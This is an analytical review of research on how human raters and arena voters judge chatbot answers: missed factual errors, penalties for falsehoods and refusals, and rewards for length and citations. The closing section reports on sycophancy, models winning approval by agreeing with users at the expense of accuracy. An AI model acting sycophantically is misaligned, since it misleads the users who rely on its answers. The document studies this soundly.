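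Some crowdworkers don't pay attention. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports spending almost £800 on annotations of summaries, after screening participants, running several pilots and offering a bonus for passing an attention check. The check was designed to be simple and visible, but only 24% of the crowdworkers passed it. The paper concludes that crowdworkers are unsuitable for judging long texts. Hosking's annotators were more careful, since they nearly always rated the distractors lower, but those distractors were answers to the wrong prompt, which are much easier to spot than a wrong quantity in a recipe.

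Taking the majority answer of four annotators, with a tie counted as half an error, also hides errors. If each annotator independently notices a given error 30% of the time, this method records it only about 22% of the time, although there is a 76% chance that at least one of the four notices it. A recorded rate of 21% could therefore come from annotators who each notice about 30% of the errors. Real annotators are not independent, because some errors are harder for everyone to notice, so the chance that at least one notices an error is lower than 76%.

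In a recent medical study, checkers rarely agreed on an error. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. Medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers checked the answers one short section at a time. At least two people checked each of 1,741 sections that contained a factual claim. At least one person marked an error in 408 of these sections, but everyone who checked the section marked one in only six.

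Cecil and Freedman also had GPT-5 search for errors. They gathered 834 sections where a person or the model suspected an error, or where they had planted one themselves. Medical experts then judged these sections and found errors in 703. The original checkers had marked only about 17% of those 703 on average. This is not a general detection rate, because the researchers deliberately included 389 sections that only GPT-5 had marked. But it shows that people with relevant training miss many errors that other experts accept as real once someone points them out. GPT-5 missed about a quarter of the 703.

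The experts' verdicts are also an imperfect standard. Medical experts disagreed on 22 of the 114 sections that two of them judged, and a separate group of professional fact-checkers disagreed on 66 of 203. These experts also saw comments describing the suspected error before they finished, which may have made them more likely to find one. Some of the "missed" errors are probably claims that competent people disagree about.

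### What missed and false marks do to the weights

The second experiment lets us estimate how far the measured factuality weight of 0.35 points might be from the real penalty, but the estimate depends on which errors the people giving overall scores react to.

Suppose first that every real error lowers the overall score by the same average amount, β, whether or not the annotators marked it. If the labels are unrelated to other faults and we ignore the Lasso's shrinkage,

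measured weight = β × (p − m)

where p is the share of marked outputs that really contain an error and m is the share of unmarked outputs that do.

Of 1,000 baseline outputs, 203 would contain a factual error at the researchers' rate, and the crowdworkers would mark 43. If half of those marks are right, the crowdworkers catch 21 or 22 errors and miss about 181, which is 19% of the 957 unmarked outputs. The measured weight is then 31% of the true penalty, the difference between the 50% of marked outputs and the 19% of unmarked outputs that contain an error. The table gives the result for other shares of correct marks.

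| Share of marks that are correct | Detection rate | Measured weight as a share of true penalty | True penalty behind a weight of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21% | 83% | 0.42 points |
| 80% | 17% | 62% | 0.56 points |
| 50% | 11% | 31% | 1.13 points |

False marks distort the measured weight of an error more than missed errors do. If crowdworkers miss four errors in five but never mark an error that isn't there, the measured weight is still fairly close to the truth, because most unmarked outputs are error-free. If half the marks are wrong, a factual error could in truth lower the score by more than the 0.95 points measured for a refusal.

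Hosking and colleagues don't report how many of the crowdworkers' marks were correct. In the medical study, the experts confirmed about 84% of the errors the original checkers marked, and the fact-checkers confirmed 71%. If the crowdworkers were about as accurate, the true penalty would be near 0.6 points. They may have been less accurate, since they marked distractors as false even when only the prompt was wrong.

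Suppose instead that scores fall only for errors that the annotators noticed. If all their marks are correct, each noticed error lowers the score by 0.35 points and the other 79% of errors do not affect it. The average penalty for a real error is then about 0.07 points, a fifth of the measured weight. This average stays the same if some marks are false. If only half the marks are correct, for example, each noticed error must lower the score by twice as much to produce the same measured weight, but there are half as many noticed errors.

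So the same weight of 0.35 is compatible with an average penalty of 0.07 points or of more than a full point. Both figures use error rates from the second experiment, because nobody checked the crowdworkers' labels in the first. The second assumption seems more accurate, because the people who only gave overall scores probably noticed even fewer errors than the annotators did. If so, overall scores are less sensitive to false statements than the measured weight suggests.

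Hosking and colleagues could test this with data they already have. Crowdworkers gave overall scores to the same outputs that the researchers checked by hand, so regressing those scores on the researchers' labels would directly estimate how much a real error lowers the score. With about 58 factual errors among 283 outputs, the estimate would be rough (a standard error of about 0.12 points if scores have a standard deviation of 0.8), but easily precise enough to distinguish a penalty of 0.07 from one of 1.13.

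### Programmers who could run the code

Programmers can run code to see whether it works, an advantage that someone checking a news summary lacks. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, tested whether this helps. They put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. Labelling the answers sentence by sentence took about 216 hours of work. In the version published at the CHI conference in 2024, 52% of the answers contained an error. Current models are far better at programming, so this figure does not apply to them.

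The researchers then asked 12 people with programming experience, 11 of them students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human answers from Stack Overflow. Each had 20 minutes and covered about five questions, rating both answers for correctness before choosing the one they preferred. They could search the web and read documentation, and all of them tested some code, but they could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

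The participants failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time, which is much better than the crowdworkers' record, even though they had only about four minutes for each pair of answers. Running code helps people find errors, and many of ChatGPT's mistakes were misunderstandings of the whole question, which are easier to see than one false detail. Because the result comes from 12 people and 56 pairs of ratings, the true rate could be more than ten percentage points higher or lower.

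Seven participants said that ChatGPT's thorough, readable explanations had convinced them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between participants' familiarity with a topic and whether they missed errors, although only a very strong link would have shown up in such a small sample.

Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time. (Hosking and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study and give 39%, which in the published version is how often participants missed wrong answers.) Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77% were wrong. But ChatGPT had answered five of the study's eight questions wrongly, so if participants had ignored correctness and seen all the questions equally often, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong. The reported 77% is consistent with 17 choices out of 22,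 which is too few to distinguish it from 63%.

Participants showed no sign of preferring ChatGPT's answers only when those answers were correct, yet ten of the twelve named correctness as a main reason for their choices. They seem to have cared about errors but not noticed them.

### Checking without being asked

People who use a chatbot for their own purposes have no checklist of errors to look for, and the answers they get often contain no factual claims to check. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, fact-checked 50 random conversations from PRISM, a 2023 collection in which people rated answers on topics of their own choosing. Most of the conversations were about recommendations, feelings, morals or politics, and only 12 responses contained factual claims. Nine of those had at least one error. With so few responses, the true share of factual responses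 with errors could be anywhere from about half to nine in ten, and the models are old.

The researchers allowed themselves up to 30 minutes for each claim, ten times what Hosking's annotators typically spent on a whole pair of outputs. They needed the time because most of the errors were plausible, such as a number that was slightly off or an invented book by a real author, and some were false statistics that reputable sources had repeated. In two conversations, the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to show a tendency, since a person choosing at random would sometimes do the same.

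Whether users found errors depended heavily on what they already knew or believed. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it invented something. Another asked whether Covid vaccines were safe and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda, so this user would have given accurate replies lower preference scores.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, examined who checks a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. The answer was wrong half the time. Participants earned a small bonus for accuracy. They could question the chatbot further, click a search button or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

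On a typical question, about 37% of participants opened no other page. Most people either always checked or never did; 82 opened an ordinary web page for every question, and 63 never opened one. People who trusted chatbots checked less. Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked it. These participants had money at stake and knew their browsing was being recorded, so people at home probably check less.

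When the chatbot was wrong, participants who opened more ordinary web pages were not detectably more accurate. This is partly because Yazan and colleagues deliberately picked questions on which sources conflict. One question was which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant diversity. The chatbot wrongly answered Venezuela, and a Wikipedia article also ranked Venezuela above Colombia, the answer that more recent counts support. An annotator who followed Hosking's instruction to check facts on Wikipedia or Google might have found support for the error.

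Half the participants saw a friendly version of the chatbot, with emojis and enthusiastic phrases. When the chatbot was wrong, their odds of agreeing with it were about twice those of participants who saw the neutral version. This resembles the effect of an assertive tone, but the evidence is weak. The result only just reached statistical significance in a study that tested many effects, and the friendly version did not detectably reduce accuracy.

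Yazan and colleagues first planned to take all their questions from Search Arena, a part of Arena for models that search the web, choosing questions for which voters had judged both answers bad. Newer models could answer most of these correctly, so the researchers had to write five of the six questions themselves. If this is typical, a growing share of the errors that remain in today's answers can't be settled by a quick search, and evaluators may find an even smaller share of the errors than Hosking's crowdworkers did in 2023.

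## Do people choose accurate answers when they know which answer is accurate?

Crowdworkers miss most factual errors, which must explain part of the low weight on factuality. But people might also notice a false statement and not mind it much. The average penalty for an error depends on both:

average penalty = share of raters who notice × penalty among those who notice

People may fail to penalize errors because they don't notice them or because they don't mind them. Researchers can separate these explanations by telling people which statements are false. Nearly everyone then notices the errors, so how much they penalize them shows how much they mind.

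### Text with and without truth marks

*Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024) reports four experiments of this kind with 300 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Each participant chose five times between two prepared responses from an early version of ChatGPT and earned 50 cents for about three minutes' work.

In the first experiment, participants compared a plain response with a version of the same response in which true facts were bold and underlined, false ones were grey and crossed out, and opinions were unmarked. They preferred the plain version in 223 of 370 choices, or about 60%.

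In the second experiment, the researchers hid the rejected version after each choice and asked whether a particular sentence in the chosen one was true, false or not a factual claim. Anyone who answered wrongly had to wait 30 seconds before trying again. The share of choices for plain text fell to 51% (192 of 375).

The plain and marked versions were equally accurate, because the marks changed only how the statements looked. Participants saw the two versions side by side, so they could already tell which statements were false even if they chose the plain one. The marks were therefore of little further use in the first experiment. In the second, they could help participants with the question, and more people kept them. Participants commented that the marked version was more convenient for checking facts and the plain one was neater.

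The fall from 60% to 51% could still be due to chance. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues treated each person's five choices as independent, but someone who dislikes the marks will probably reject them every time. A correlation of only about 0.16 between one person's choices would make the difference statistically insignificant.

Some participants also seem to have ignored the marks. Of those who kept the marked version, 26% got the question wrong, even though the formatting showed them the answer. A few may have disagreed with the marks, and others probably weren't paying attention to them.

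People may simply dislike crossed-out text. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways of showing how reliable each part of a response was. Participants most liked a version that coloured phrases by factuality score, and they trusted it more than unstyled text. The 60% result is therefore better evidence that people dislike crossed-out text than that they dislike being told what is false.

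### A confident falsehood or an admission of ignorance

The other two experiments come closer to testing whether people mind falsehoods. Participants saw pairs of responses about events too recent for ChatGPT to have information about. One response said that the model might not have the answer, and the other gave false information. The instructions explained this difference before participants chose. In the first experiment, participants preferred the false response in 247 of 355 choices (69.6%). In the second, which added a true-or-false question and the same 30-second wait, they preferred it in 273 of 400 (68.25%).

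This split is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if every participant had chosen the same way all five times, so that the 355 choices were really only 71 independent ones, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in a thousand experiments.

The paper reports the results of the third experiment inconsistently. A table that breaks the choices down by gender lists 247 for the admission of ignorance and 108 for the falsehood, but the main text gives the reverse. The table's row labels are probably swapped, because the abstract and a later comparison agree with the main text. If the labels were right, adding a question about truth would have cut the share choosing the admission from 70% to 32%, which would be very strange.

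Participants appear to have often chosen an answer they knew was false, but their only alternative was the admission, which gave them no information about the event. None of the four experiments offered a true, informative answer alongside a false, informative one, so they can't show whether people would still choose a falsehood if the truth were available.

The participants also had little at stake, since they hadn't asked the questions, weren't going to use the answers, and earned the same whichever response they chose. The follow-up question added little pressure to choose the accurate response, because anyone who chose the false one only had to remember that it was false. About 85% of those who chose it answered correctly. The rest had to wait 30 seconds, which was worth about eight cents at their rate of pay.

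Stakes affect how people treat confident answers. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. When they rewarded accuracy and penalised errors, participants followed the advice less and declined more often, though still far less often than people without access to AI. Nobody told participants the advice was wrong, so this is evidence more about whether people notice errors than about whether they object to them. It still suggests that experiments without stakes exaggerate people's preference for confident answers.

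Participants' choices were very different from what they said about accuracy. In the last experiment, they rated the importance of ChatGPT providing only accurate information at 4.8 out of 5 on average, and the importance of it providing information even if incorrect at 1.25. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare them to people who say they prefer healthy food and then choose junk food. Alternatively, when asked to pick the response they preferred, participants may have thought they were being asked which one read better. Many people who rate chatbot answers may interpret the request the same way.

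### True answers, false answers and refusals

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) included the missing option, a true and informative answer. The researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write a correct answer and a false one to each question, on subjects such as health, law and physics, and checked both. In February 2026, they showed 18 questions to each of 599 American adults. Each question came with one answer, either correct or false. In four of the five groups, some answers were refusals instead. Participants rated their satisfaction with every answer from 1 to 5, and rated the accuracy of all answers except refusals. The researchers did not tell them which answers were false.

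Participants rated their satisfaction with correct answers about 0.75 points higher than with false ones, and with false answers roughly 1.6 points higher than with refusals. Refusals without an explanation averaged 1.2. When two of the 18 answers were refusals, adding a reason, such as not finding enough relevant information, raised their average to 1.9, but a reason made no clear difference when there were four refusals.

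Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, but liked them better than refusals. They had only partly noticed the falsehoods, so this preference does not show that they were indifferent to accuracy. The reported averages imply accuracy scores of about 3.1 out of 5 for false answers and about 3.9 for correct ones, so a typical participant thought a false answer was moderately accurate.

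The gap in satisfaction between correct and false answers was almost as large as the gap in perceived accuracy, and the two gaps shrank together. Nahar and colleagues also measured need for cognitive closure, a person's desire for definite answers and dislike of uncertainty.

| Need for closure | Gap in perceived accuracy | Gap in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.75 |
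| High | 0.72 | 0.67 |

At all three levels, satisfaction fell by about 0.9 points for each one-point drop in perceived accuracy. People with a high need for closure penalised false answers less, but they also had more trouble telling false answers from true ones.

If the same rate continued to the bottom of the scale, an answer that everyone knew was completely false would get a satisfaction score of about 1.1, close to the score for an unexplained refusal. This extrapolation goes far beyond the data, and participants probably gave accuracy more weight because they were asked about it on every question. Even so, it suggests that false answers did well here largely because people partly believed them.

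### What people say they value and what they reward

Researchers can use PRISM, the 2023 dataset of rated conversations, to compare people's stated priorities with their ratings. Participants usually had about six conversations each, some on any topic they liked, some about their values, and some about a controversial topic. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer. After each conversation, participants judged their top-rated answer on seven qualities, including factuality, and said how much each quality had mattered to their choice.

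Before this, they had rated factuality as almost as important as helpfulness and had described in their own words how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale classified these descriptions and found that 49% asked for truthfulness, more than twice the share for any other value. Many wanted the model to admit uncertainty; one person wrote, "If you do not know an answer, don't make one up". The Mechanical Turk workers mostly chose answers that did the opposite. Those who wrote the descriptions also differed on what they meant by truth, with some wanting cited sources or expert consensus and others wanting unpopular views free of "political correctness".

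Chen and colleagues measured each quality from the text and found almost no link between people's priorities and their ratings. They then scored each model by how other participants had judged its answers on that quality. With this measure, people who prioritised a quality gave higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong on it.

The results for factuality alone follow a similar pattern but are less certain. The table shows how much more a person rewards each measure of factuality when their priority for factuality is one standard deviation higher. The figures are extra rating points, out of 100, for a one-standard-deviation increase in the measure, with the other two measures held fixed.

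| Measure of factuality | Extra reward | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Density of numbers and capitalised words | −0.36 | 0.28 |
| Mix of text features that predicts perceived factuality | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Other participants' view of the model's factuality | 0.71 | 0.34 |

Only the last figure is distinguishable from zero, and it is barely so. It would no longer be distinguishable after a standard correction for testing seven qualities at once. The density measure is not distinguishable from zero when tested without the other two (−0.30, with a standard error of 0.28).

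None of these measures shows whether an answer was true. The density of numbers and capitalised words was almost unrelated to how factual people thought an answer was, and length was the strongest predictor. The third measure is an average of other people's impressions, which they gave only for answers they had already rated highest. Models that seemed factual also tended to seem good on the other six qualities, with an average correlation of 0.92 between the seven. Chen and colleagues removed this shared impression of quality and still found a link between priorities and ratings, though on average it was about a third as strong. They recommend having independent annotators judge factual correctness.

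People who care about factuality therefore seem to reward answers that look factual to them. They would presumably also penalise an error they recognised, so when they prefer an inaccurate answer, it seems more likely that they missed the error than that they didn't mind it. PRISM can't settle this, however, because few of its conversations contain factual claims.

### Ratings with no stable preference behind them

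Both explanations assume that raters have a preference to express. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some ratings reflect no preference. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, in which people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Such answers are called non-attitudes. The person has no opinion but answers anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so it may be different next time.

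The researchers found 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM where one person had scored nearly the same content twice. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of those 136, the prompt, response and model were identical, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. One participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 89 and 15 to the same accurate answer about geocaching, a treasure-hunting hobby.

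Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes such as not reading the response, and one as a real but unsettled view. Eight cases concerned factual questions, and they classified seven of those as non-attitudes. They reasoned that a correct answer to a factual question gives people little basis for a strong preference.

The researchers acknowledge that this classification relies on their own judgement, and that it can't show how common non-attitudes are because they examined only inconsistent ratings. A simpler explanation for some of the cases is that PRISM participants often rated several answers side by side, and the researchers did not require the competing answers to match. The same greeting might deserve a high score next to three bad replies and a low one next to three better ones.

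The paper's most important caveat is that people probably do have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. A false statement makes a response clearly worse only if the rater notices it. Two answers that differ only in a date look equally good to someone who doesn't know the correct date, so that person may choose between them arbitrarily. An apparent lack of preference for accuracy could therefore be another result of raters not noticing errors.

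Arbitrary ratings alone also can't explain why raters penalize false statements less than refusals. If 30% of raters gave scores at random, the measured penalty for every error would be 70% of the penalty among the other raters, so the order of the penalties would stay the same. The order would change only if people rated more arbitrarily when an answer contained a factual error than when it contained a refusal. That is plausible, since a refusal is obvious to everyone.

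### What equal scores for a true and a false answer mean

Suppose an answer with a false date and an otherwise identical correct answer both average 4 out of 5. If the raters didn't notice the error, their scores show only how good the answer looked to them, not whether they found the error acceptable. They might have scored it much lower if someone had pointed out the error.

If the raters noticed the error and didn't mind it, the score fairly reflects their preferences, and pointing out the error wouldn't change the score.

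If the raters had no stable preference, the two averages could match because the individual scores were largely arbitrary. Recruiting more raters would make each average more precise, but it wouldn't make the scores less arbitrary. Asking the same raters again would be more useful, because large changes in their scores would show that their preferences weren't stable.

Pairwise votes have the same ambiguity. If 20% of voters notice the false date and always vote for the correct answer, while the other 80% see no difference and choose at random, the correct answer wins 60% of the votes. It would also win 60% if every voter noticed the error but cared about it only slightly. The Bradley–Terry model gives the correct answer the same lead in strength, about 0.41, in both cases. Telling all the voters which date was wrong would raise the correct answer's share towards 100% in the first case but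 leave it at 60% in the second.

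## What do people reward when they do not check the facts?

Voters who miss a false date can usually still choose between two answers by their other differences. One answer may be longer, cite more sources or agree with something the user said. Suppose 20% of voters notice the error and vote for the correct answer, while the other 80% judge by these differences. The wrong answer wins if more than 62.5% of that second group prefer it, because 62.5% of 80% is half of all voters.

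Outputs with a confident tone tend to get higher scores. Researchers have used ordinary voting data to estimate the effects of several other visible features, without asking voters for their reasons.

### Adding features to the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model explains each vote by the strengths of the two models alone. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added a term for the features of the answers:

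P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + γz)))

Here z measures how much more of a feature answer A has than answer B, and the coefficient γ measures how far votes lean towards that feature. For length, Li and colleagues used

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Length is counted in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. A difference of 20 tokens gives z = 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but z = 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. Comparing the coefficients of different features also requires putting the features on a common scale.

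Fitting the model to the votes now gives γ as well as the strengths. If γ is 0.3 and the two language models are equally strong, an answer that scores one unit higher on the feature wins about 57% of the votes.

Li and colleagues used the method to adjust for length, headings, bold text and lists. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models at the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up.

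A positive coefficient means that answers with more of a feature win more often, but voters may have chosen those answers for some other reason. Suppose voters ignore length and always pick the more accurate answer, and the longer answer is more accurate in 60% of pairs. The longer answer then wins 60% of the votes. If the answers in each pair differ by one unit of length, the length coefficient γ is about 0.41.

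Including the models' strengths removes only part of this problem. A strength accounts for a model's average quality, but the same model answers some prompts better than others. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps can make an answer both longer and better. Arena similarly warns about its later adjustment for sentiment, since a positive tone may go with a good answer.

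### Citations on Search Arena

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this method to study models that search the web and cite what they find. They collected 12,652 votes from visitors to Arena between March and May 2025. Visitors asked for a simple fact in only about a fifth of the prompts. In the rest, they asked for analysis, recommendations, summaries and so on.

The coefficient was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, one that is a unit longer wins about 58% of the time, and one that is a unit higher in citations wins about 55%. Miroyan and colleagues describe the features as normalised differences but don't state the size of a unit. If a unit is one standard deviation, the usual choice, roughly a third of pairs differ by at least that much. If it is the raw proportion in the formula for z, a unit is the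 gap between an answer with citations and an answer with none, and the effects are much less impressive.

The length effect was less than half as large for factual lookups, at 0.156. In the earlier example, 20% of voters notice a false date. If the other voters responded to length as Search Arena voters did on average, the wrong answer would have to be about one and a half units longer than the correct one to win. With the coefficient for factual lookups, it would have to be more than three units longer, which would be rare if a unit is one standard deviation. So if a fifth of voters notice the error, length alone should seldom make a wrong answer to a simple factual question win.

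To check whether cited sources supported the claims, Miroyan and colleagues downloaded more than 20,000 of the pages cited in a sample of about 800 conversations. A Gemini model split each answer into claims and labeled the cited page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Human experts checked some of the labels. The researchers then added the number of citations of each kind to the Bradley–Terry model.

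Miroyan and colleagues found that irrelevant citations improved a response's chance of winning almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). For either type, a one-unit increase in the normalised difference between two responses raises an even chance of winning to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that users may respond to the mere presence of citations.

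That is a reasonable reading, but this part of the study is small. With 800 votes and features measured in standard deviations, each coefficient has a standard error of at least 0.07. The first two coefficients could be nearly equal partly by luck, and a penalty of 0.1 for contradicting citations could go undetected. Longer answers also tend to contain more claims, and so more citations of every kind. Miroyan and colleagues don't mention holding length fixed in this analysis, so length may explain part of both effects.

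The label "irrelevant" also covers a range of faults. Some of the claims were fabricated, but others went slightly beyond what the source supported or cited a page on a related topic. Claims in this second group can be true and useful, so a voter who likes one is not necessarily mistaken about the facts. Miroyan and colleagues call their whole analysis "purely correlational" and point out that factuality may correlate with the number of citations. A system that finds more good pages can both cite more sources and get more facts right.

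Visitors were assigned at random to see citations in either the provider's own style or a standard format, and the style made no significant difference to their votes. A similar experiment that added or removed the citations themselves at random would show whether citations win votes.

In another test, visitors to the ordinary Arena compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search, and the researchers hid the citations. Across all 544 comparisons the two versions did about equally well, but on factual lookups voters significantly preferred the version with search. The hidden citations can't explain that preference, but voters may have recognised better facts or liked the exact dates and figures that a search tends to supply.

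### When researchers vote

Voters on SciArena, a site for questions about scientific literature, seem to treat bad citations very differently. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 20,000 votes. The voters in the initial phase were 102 graduate students who each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. When a second researcher from a similar field judged the same pair of answers, the two agreed 82% of the time.

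Zhao and colleagues also used the extended Bradley–Terry model. To analyze citation quality, they sampled 3,000 votes and had OpenAI's o4-mini label each citation. For the table, I converted each coefficient into the percentage chance of winning a comparison that would otherwise be even.

| Feature, one unit more | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |
| Number of citations | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
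| Supporting citations | 0.285 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 (57%) | −0.154 (46%), together with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | not significant | counted with irrelevant ones |

The researchers rewarded citations that supported the text about as much as they penalised those that didn't. The difference from Search Arena is too large to be chance, even with the small samples.

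*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 SciArena votes in which both answers had citations and one answer won. Its regression allows each effect to vary with the pair of models, the subject and the type of question. It also separates the number of citations from their variety, measured by entropy. An answer that cites four papers once each has an entropy of 2 bits. Citing the same four papers twice each doubles the number of citations but leaves the entropy at 2 bits, while citing eight different papers once each raises it to 3.

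| Feature, one standard deviation more | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Variety of citations | +1.8 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) |
| Content that the other answer lacks | +4.2 |

The figure for the number of citations is negative with variety held fixed, when extra citations are mostly repeats of sources that the answer has already cited. Adding a new source increases both variety and number, and the two effects partly cancel. This would explain why Zhao and colleagues, who did not measure variety, found only a small positive effect.

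The length effect disappeared in the reanalysis, probably because Hou and colleagues also measured how much information each answer contained that the other did not. Longer answers usually contain more information. If researchers were rewarding that extra information, a regression that left it out would show an effect of length instead. This could also explain some of the length effect on Search Arena, where nobody has tried this control.

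### Expertise, task or method

The two sites differ in several ways besides their users' expertise, and some of these could account for much of the gap. We therefore can't conclude from the gap alone that experts check citations and the public doesn't.

The task may explain the lower reward for length. On Search Arena, the length coefficient for factual lookups was 0.156, close to SciArena's 0.141, although the same general public rewarded length much more on other prompts. People with a narrow question may want a shorter answer.

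Expertise doesn't always remove the preference for length either. Hou and colleagues also analysed ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions for which PhD-level annotators had compared answers. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with a 21.4-point higher chance of winning. This figure comes from only 169 comparisons between the same two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the regression had no term for which model wrote which answer. If one model wrote answers that were both longer and better, the regression would attribute the effect of their quality to length. The result is therefore weak evidence that experts prefer longer answers, though it also makes it hard to claim that length doesn't affect their judgments.

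Differences in design could explain why the number of citations mattered so little on SciArena. Search Arena's systems find their own sources, but both models in a SciArena comparison receive the same 30 extracts from papers, so a longer list of citations can't be a sign of a better search. SciArena also removes headings and bold text and puts all citations in the same format, which leaves fewer surface differences to sway a vote.

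The labels could partly explain why researchers penalised bad citations, which neither design difference explains. Zhao and colleagues merged irrelevant and contradicting citations into one category, so a strong dislike of contradictions could make the combined figure negative even if researchers didn't mind irrelevance. The labelling models also worked from different material, a paper extract in one study and a whole web page in the other.

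Still, expertise is a plausible explanation. A researcher who knows a field can often tell without opening a paper that it is irrelevant to a claim. Someone asking about a new phone or a news story rarely knows the cited pages, so they can't easily tell which links are irrelevant. Annotators in both SciArena and ResearchQA had access to the cited sources, but it isn't clear how often they looked at them.

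In ResearchQA, annotators also penalised mismatched citations, which readers can spot without knowing the literature. Some answers had a citation number with no matching entry in the reference list, or an entry that the text never cited. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points.

A direct test would show the same answers to researchers and members of the public, with some citations randomly swapped for irrelevant ones. Hou and colleagues ran a similar experiment with language models as the judges. When they changed the publication years or scrambled the titles in one answer's reference list, all four judge models chose that answer less often, by 6 to 20 points. Attaching the wrong web addresses to the titles made a difference of only 2 to 4 points. Nobody has yet reported such an experiment with human voters on these sites.

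### Search engines in 2023

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), an earlier audit of AI search, found an even starker pattern, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers put 1,450 queries to each of four systems in February and March 2023. Mechanical Turk annotators, screened and trained for the task, rated how fluent and helpful each answer was before they went through its citations, so checking the citations could not influence the ratings.

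The answers averaged 4.48 out of 5 for fluency and 4.50 for perceived utility, but their citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. Only 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied, a measure Liu and colleagues call citation precision.

| System | Perceived utility | Sentences fully supported | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
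| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |

YouChat supported only about one sentence in nine with citations, yet it got the highest utility rating. Bing Chat had the most precise citations and the lowest utility rating. Across the four systems, the correlation between citation precision and utility was −0.96.

Liu and colleagues' explanation is that some systems copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited, not that people like bad citations. Copied text nearly always matches its source, so precision is high, but it may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution that were accurately cited but irrelevant. Its sentences were also the closest to their sources by a standard measure of overlap. If they are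 right, annotators were penalising irrelevance, which also had a larger weight than factual errors in the Hosking experiment.

A correlation based on four systems is weak evidence, and Liu and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they grouped the results by type of question instead of by system. Precision and utility then rose together. Precision was 77.4% and utility 4.62 on Google queries with a short answer, compared with 74.8% and 4.55 on those with only a long answer, and 73.5% and 4.52 on those with neither. Easier questions presumably produced answers that were both better supported and more helpful. So the audit doesn't show a general trade-off between good citations and satisfied users.

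The study by Liu and colleagues shows that people can find an answer helpful when much of it lacks supporting citations, but not whether the unsupported sentences were false. Liu and colleagues stress that they measured verifiability, not factuality, so a true sentence with no citation counted against a system.

### Agreement with the user

People may also reward an answer for agreeing with them. When a model gains approval this way at the expense of accuracy or good advice, AI researchers call it sycophancy. A user who believes something false is especially unlikely to notice the factual error in an answer that repeats it.

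In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for this preference in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of being chosen, with the other features held fixed.

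Responses were more likely to win if they matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences, and also if they were truthful. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis under different conditions, matching the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one.

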